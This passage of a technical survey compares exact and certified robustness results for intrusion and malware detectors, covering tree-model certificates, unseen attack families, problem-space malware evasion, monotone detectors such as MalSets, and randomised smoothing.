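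In another of Zaro's results, a search that tries values on either side of the trees' thresholds reduced XGBoost's detection to 99.7% at ε = 0.2, which is below the certified rate. No attack can push detection below a certified minimum on the same flows with the same permitted changes, so the two percentages must have been measured on different bases. The certified rate most likely leaves out flows that the detector had missed before any change.

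These results give two points on a survival curve, at distances 0.2 and 0.5, but not the exact minimal distance for any flow. If a flow is certified at 0.2 and has an evasion at 0.5, its minimal distance lies somewhere between. For the great majority of flows, the results show only that the minimal distance is above 0.5. Finding the minimal adversarial cost would also require assigning a cost to each change.

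The box includes combinations of feature values that real traffic can't have, because many features are linked. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. At least 74% of the altered flows in Zaro's faster attacks broke such a link. The exact search enforced whole numbers and the order of minimum, mean and maximum, but Zaro doesn't list the other links among its constraints. If the search left them out, the certified rates are still valid, but some of the 55 evasions may be impossible in practice.

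The fixed features are a greater concern. An attacker controls its own computer's initial window size and can influence a server's replies by sending different requests. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) places some traffic features between those an attacker controls and those it can't affect, because an attacker can influence them indirectly by repeating its behaviour over many flows. If real attackers can change some of the 40 features that Zaro held fixed, the certified rates may be too high.

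Zaro also tested two neural networks, but only with attacks. The best attack on a convolutional network left 90.9% of flows detected at ε = 0.2 and 18.7% at ε = 0.5. These are upper bounds on worst-case detection, so we can't conclude from them that the network is as safe as the trees, even at ε = 0.2.

### Attacks the detector has never seen

The certified rates apply only to small changes to known attacks. To test the detectors on new attacks, Zaro retrained them six times, each time leaving out one family of attacks, and measured how many flows from that family they detected.

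| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

The last two families have only 221 and 32 test flows, so their rates are unreliable. Even for larger families, the result could depend on which flows were in the training sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three.

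The two kinds of result are compatible because a certified box covers only the immediate surroundings of an attack in the training data, and a new kind of attack may lie far outside every box. XGBoost's certified rate was as high as the random forest's, but XGBoost caught only about half as many unseen attacks. On a second dataset, both tree models still detected at least 99% of known attacks under adversarial perturbations of up to 0.2. For unseen attack families, the random forest detected an average of 83.3% and XGBoost 71.0%.

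The threshold matters here too. XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.966 on unseen attack families because it usually gave their attacks more suspicious scores than harmless traffic. But it missed most of those attacks when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless flows.

### Why one study finds weakness and the other robustness

Both studies tested random forests and XGBoost with exact methods, but they differ in almost everything else.

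| | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30, with two or three values each | 82 numerical measurements |
| Permitted changes | all 30, upwards only | 42, up or down |
| Limit on the attacker | total cost | a separate limit for each feature |
| Threshold | probability of 0.5 | 1% false alarms |

The kind of limit on the attacker may matter most. A phisher can use 2 units to move the most influential feature across its whole range. An attacker in the intrusion study can adjust 42 features slightly but can't move any of them far beyond its limit, however much effort it makes. The fixed features may be just as important. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' decisions depend on the server's replies and other features that can't change, but didn't test this.

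The thresholds also favour the intrusion detectors. Judging by their accuracy and detection rates, the phishing models appear to flag about 2% to 5% of legitimate sites. Reducing that to 1% would require a higher threshold, which could only make a given phishing page easier to disguise. The intrusion detectors separate known attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, so the threshold at which they flag 1% of harmless traffic is probably well below a probability of 0.5, and an attacker has to make a flow look very ordinary to pass.

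Other studies suggest that the subject matter is not the main cause. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* used the same random-search attack on phishing and intrusion data and let it change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets up to this limit, was 0.36 for XGBoost on phishing and 0.30 on an intrusion dataset. For random forests it was 0.79 on phishing and 0.18 on intrusion, the reverse of the contrast between Allagan and colleagues' results and Zaro's. The result also depended on the attack. The same XGBoost phishing detector averaged 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, because small changes to an input rarely changed the score, so the estimated gradients were close to zero.

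Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, moved attack flows towards the average harmless flow by changing 23 of 29 features. Moving them a fifth of the way cut XGBoost's detection rate from 99.9% to 45%. For some flows, these changes are much larger than those Zaro's certificates cover, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. If the average is 500 packets, moving a 10-packet flow a fifth of the way gives it 108, almost eleven times as many, while Zaro's smaller box typically allows a factor of about 1.9. The datasets and models also differ.

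Separating these causes would require applying one measure to both datasets and then changing one condition at a time. The smallest number of features that an attacker must change would work as the measure because the tree program can compute it for both. Both detectors should first have the same false-alarm rate. The attacker should then be allowed to change all 82 intrusion features. If the minimum number of changes drops sharply, Zaro's explanation is probably right. The corresponding test on the phishing data is to hold links, certificates and forms fixed and see whether the minimum rises. Adding the box's limits back to the intrusion search would show how much of the robustness comes from forbidding large changes. If evading the intrusion detectors still took many more changes than evading the phishing detectors under equal conditions, the most likely cause would be the data or the way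 the models use it.

### What an exact result should report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a minimal adversarial cost or a certified rate:

- Which inputs the result covers, how many there are, and how the researchers chose them. An input that the detector already misses costs the attacker nothing, and leaving such inputs out raises the average.
- What share of inputs had no evasion, and whether the search proved that none exists or only that none exists within its budget. The median should come with a note on whether it includes these inputs.
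- How many searches ran out of time, at which budget and for which model. A total over all runs can hide a setting in which most searches failed.
- Both bounds. For a single input, these are the cheapest verified evasion and the highest cost that the search has ruled out. For a rate, they are the values with all undecided inputs counted first as evasions and then as detected.
- The decision threshold and the false-alarm rate it produces on data that played no part in setting it. When Zaro tested on later traffic than the threshold was set on, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to about 1.5%.
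- The permitted changes and their costs, with the results of changing them. Multiplying every cost by the same number tells a reader nothing new, because the minimum simply rises in proportion. It is more useful to change one cost at a time, or add one action that the attacker might have, and report the point at which the cheapest evasion switches to a different route.

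## Malware detectors: from feature vector to working program

Many malware detectors classify a program without running it, using features such as the permissions it requests, the functions it imports and the web addresses in its code. An exact search can find the smallest change to these features that evades the detector, but the result is useful to an attacker only if some working program has the new features and still does the same harm. There is no general way to construct such a program from a list of features. One change to the code can also alter dozens of features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

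### Adding features but never removing them

Early work dealt with this problem by restricting the changes. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They represented each app as a vector of 545,333 bits, one for each feature found in the collection. The average app has only 48 of these features.

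The attack could only turn 0s into 1s, because removing a feature might remove code that the malware needs. It could add only features declared in the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions. Adding one takes a single line and doesn't interfere with the existing code. In a transformation graph, these changes are one-way edges of weight 1, and the attacker could add at most 20 features.

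The greedy saliency attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malware that a network had detected, depending on the network. For the three networks on which Grosse and colleagues then tested defences, it disguised 63% to 69%. Because the search was greedy, it may have missed ways to disguise more of the malware with at most 20 additions.

The defences gave little protection. Restricting the networks to manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99%. Defensive distillation lowered the rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the network then missed more unaltered malware. Retraining on altered malware changed the rate by only a few percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

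Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) state in the published version of *Adversarial examples for malware detection* that their technique guarantees the malware still works. This is plausible for one-line additions, but their experiments altered feature vectors, not apps. A defender could also undo many of the additions by deleting unused permissions and undeclared components before running the detector.

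### Conditions for a real attack

That last objection comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the feature space, which contains vectors, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs. In the problem space, an attack has to meet four conditions:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker is able to make the change. For example, an attacker may be able to add code but not remove it.
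- **Preserved semantics.** The program still does what the attacker needs. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same, so researchers rely on tests.
- **Plausibility.** The program looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change survives any cleaning that the defender does first, such as removing redundant code.

Meeting these conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Let φ(z) be the feature vector of program z, and suppose the attacker wants to change it from x to x + δ. The altered program z′ will usually have the features

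φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the *side-effect features*. A new function call, for instance, may need parameters and imports that are features too. Side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether real apps could meet all four conditions, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked two linear detectors by adding code from benign apps to malware, and took side effects into account when choosing the code. Their code-editing software crashed on between 10.5% and 26.7% of the apps they tried to alter, depending on the detector and the required confidence. All the others evaded their target detector. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The altered apps installed and started on an emulator, but the claim that their malicious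 behaviour survived rests mainly on how the method adds code.

### Which way the error runs

As the four-signal example showed, leaving out real actions can make a graph's minimum cost too high, and including impossible ones can make it too low. For programs, the minimum is a valid lower bound on a real attacker's cost if, for every action that turns a program z into a program z′ at cost c, the graph has a path from φ(z) to φ(z′) that costs at most c.

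This is because joining the paths that correspond to a real attack's actions gives a path in the graph that ends at the same evading vector and costs no more than the attack. The graph's minimum cost therefore can't exceed the cost of any real attack. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version without costs, in which a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Their proof also assumes that the feature-space constraints permit everything a real attacker can do.

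Suppose a detector flags programs that score above 0, and a malicious program scores 3. In the graph, the attacker can add features P, Q, R and S, which lower the score by 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively. The attacker needs at least two additions, P and Q, to evade detection. If no working program can have both P and Q, a real attacker needs at least three, such as P, R and S. The graph's minimum of two is then too low, but it is still a valid lower bound.

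Suppose that a single software library contains P, R and S, and that adding it has a cost of 1. Adding the library lowers the score by 3.6, so the real minimum is 1. In the graph, the same vector has a cost of 3, which breaks the condition, and the graph's minimum of 2 is not a lower bound. An addition-only graph has the same problem if attackers can hide a suspicious feature from the detector. For example, if they can hide a feature that contributes 3.2 to the score at a cost of 1, the real minimum is again 1.

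An evasion found in the graph gives an upper bound on the real cost only after someone has built the program, checked the four conditions and added up the cost of the changes.

### Limiting the weights

One of the two detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked was Sec-SVM, a linear model designed to resist evasion by limiting the size of every weight. If no weight exceeds k in size, the distance bound from graph search implies that a program with score s needs at least s/k changed features to evade the detector. With s = 2 and k = 0.2, it needs at least ten changed features.

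This guarantee is correct for vectors, but it doesn't limit the number of changes to the program, because one block of code can add ten features. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more than 50 features on average, many more than evading the ordinary detector. But the altered apps were similar in size and other statistics whichever detector they were meant to evade. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. Bounding the number of added blocks would require knowing the largest score drop that any single block could cause, but nobody can list all the code an attacker might add.

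Sec-SVM also missed more malware than the ordinary detector, catching 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps (69%) compared with 5,330 (90%). Some of the difference may come from problems in training Sec-SVM, and the two detectors may have had different false-alarm rates.

One way to avoid the counting problem is to limit how far the score can fall when an attacker changes a chosen set of low-cost features in any way, as *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes. In a linear model with yes/no features, the score can fall by at most the sum of the absolute weights in the set. If that sum is 1.5, any program that scores above 1.5 stays flagged, even if one action changes every feature in the set. The guarantee covers a program change only if it doesn't affect features outside the set.

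### Detectors that additions can't fool

A classifier is *monotone* if raising any feature never lowers its score:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

For example, a linear model with no negative weights is monotone. If attackers can only add features, a program that such a detector flags has no adversarial example, and the defender can prove this without a search.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) extends this guarantee from vectors to programs. It starts with a list of the transformations an attacker can apply to a program. If none of these can lower any feature, and the classifier is monotone, no sequence of them can turn a detected program into an undetected one. This holds for changes of any size, which suits malware detection because victims don't look at the code.

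Adding code can lower some features, though, such as the share of a program's text made up of a certain character. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of more than 2,000 features, by running eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples. The table shows each model's AUC and the share of samples that no attack disguised.

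| Model | AUC, 40 features | Not evaded, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Not evaded, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

Monotone models on EMBER features were no safer than ordinary ones, because the attacks could lower some of those features. On the 40 chosen features, monotone models have a guarantee, but it lowered AUC by 16 to 21 percentage points. The random forest has no guarantee but was almost never evaded. Each attack had only 60 seconds per sample, so a longer or better attack might evade the random forest more often, while the monotone models' guarantee would still hold. The guarantee covers changes to the program, except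 those made by an attacker who has the source code and can remove imports.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This result doesn't help anyone find a robust detector, because the transformed feature can simply be the detector's own label, which the attacker can't change from "malicious" to "benign" if the detector is robust.

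It did inspire a practical method, ERDALT, which learns weighted sums of features that known attacks don't lower and feeds them to a monotone network. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, for example, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. Let L be the learned sums and δ₁, …, δₙ the changes in features that successive transformations cause. Then

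L(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ),

which can't be negative if every term on the right is zero or more. The proof therefore covers any number of known transformations in any order, but not new ones. Training on 1,033 attacked programs raised the share of samples not evaded on EMBER from 82% for the ordinary network to 96%, and AUC from 91.6% to 93.0%. Gimenez and colleagues call this robustness empirical, since those examples may not include everything an attacker can do.

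### What monotone detectors give up

A monotone detector can't use any feature as evidence that a program is harmless, so if it flags a malicious program, it must also flag every benign program that has all the same features and some others. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonicity reduced the detection rate of an earlier malware classifier by 13% when researchers tested it over time. The paper proposes a narrower requirement for PDF files, under which additions must not disguise malicious files but may still change the scores of harmless ones.

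In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) try to avoid most of this loss with a detector called MalSets, which treats an app as a set of text strings, one for each feature. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into a list of numbers, and MalSets keeps the highest number at each position across all the strings. If two strings give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the result is (0.9, 0.4). Adding a string with (0.3, 0.7) changes the result to (0.9, 0.7), and no added string can lower either number. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers with no negative weights, so adding features can't lower it either. But in an ordinary linear detector, added features with negative weights can cancel out signs of malware.

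MalSets takes text as input, so it can also use features that didn't exist when it was trained. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had never appeared in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, using 224,965 apps in total. They tried five attacks that could add up to 100 pieces of benign code per app, and none evaded MalSets. The proof already implies this, so the attacks mainly check that the software works as designed. The more informative result is that MalSets performed as well as the best existing detectors on unaltered apps, which earlier monotone detectors often failed to do. The detectors also learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month. An exact minimum would need recomputing after every update, but the guarantee for MalSets still holds because it comes from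 the model's structure.

The guarantee covers program changes of any size, as long as the detector still extracts every string it extracted before. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave this out of their threat model. MalSets may be especially sensitive to such attacks, since each number it keeps depends on a single string.

### Certificates from random noise

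Randomised smoothing, the voting method that CluCERT uses for text, provides a different kind of guarantee. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply it to EMBER features. For each program, they make 50 copies of the feature vector. In each copy, they set about a fifth of the groups of features to zero and add normally distributed noise to a tenth of the remaining features. If p is a lower confidence limit on the majority's share of the vote and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, they certify a radius of

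R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.78, R is about 0.23, which is supposed to mean that no vector within a straight-line distance of 0.23 gets a different label.

But the formula comes from a theorem about adding noise to every feature, and it can fail when most features get none. Suppose a model calls a program malicious if one feature is above 0.5, and the feature's value is 0.51. In 72% of copies, the feature gets no noise, so the model labels them all malicious. It also labels some of the noisy copies malicious, which raises the total to about 76%. With enough copies to measure this share precisely, the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. Yet lowering the feature by only 0.02, to 0.49, reduces the malicious share to about 4% and flips the label.

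Even a correct radius R would apply only to feature vectors, so a defender would still have to prove that the attacker's changes to the program move its vector by less than R. With σ = 0.3, a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius of at most about 0.3. Unless the features are rescaled, changing any count by 1 moves the vector farther than that.

The experiments don't show much benefit against real program changes either. When Giri and colleagues ran malware through a tool that rewrites programs without changing what they do, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it and the smoothed one 99.86%. A large gap appeared only when they also added noise directly to the feature vectors. At the highest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%, but the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise. Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on unaltered programs,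 where the smoothed detector scored 99.81% and the ordinary one 99.75%.

Giri and colleagues review some earlier smoothing methods that work on a program's raw bytes instead. These methods certify that the label stays the same if an attacker overwrites or appends a limited block of bytes. The certificates cover changes to the program itself, but not a rewrite that alters bytes throughout the file.
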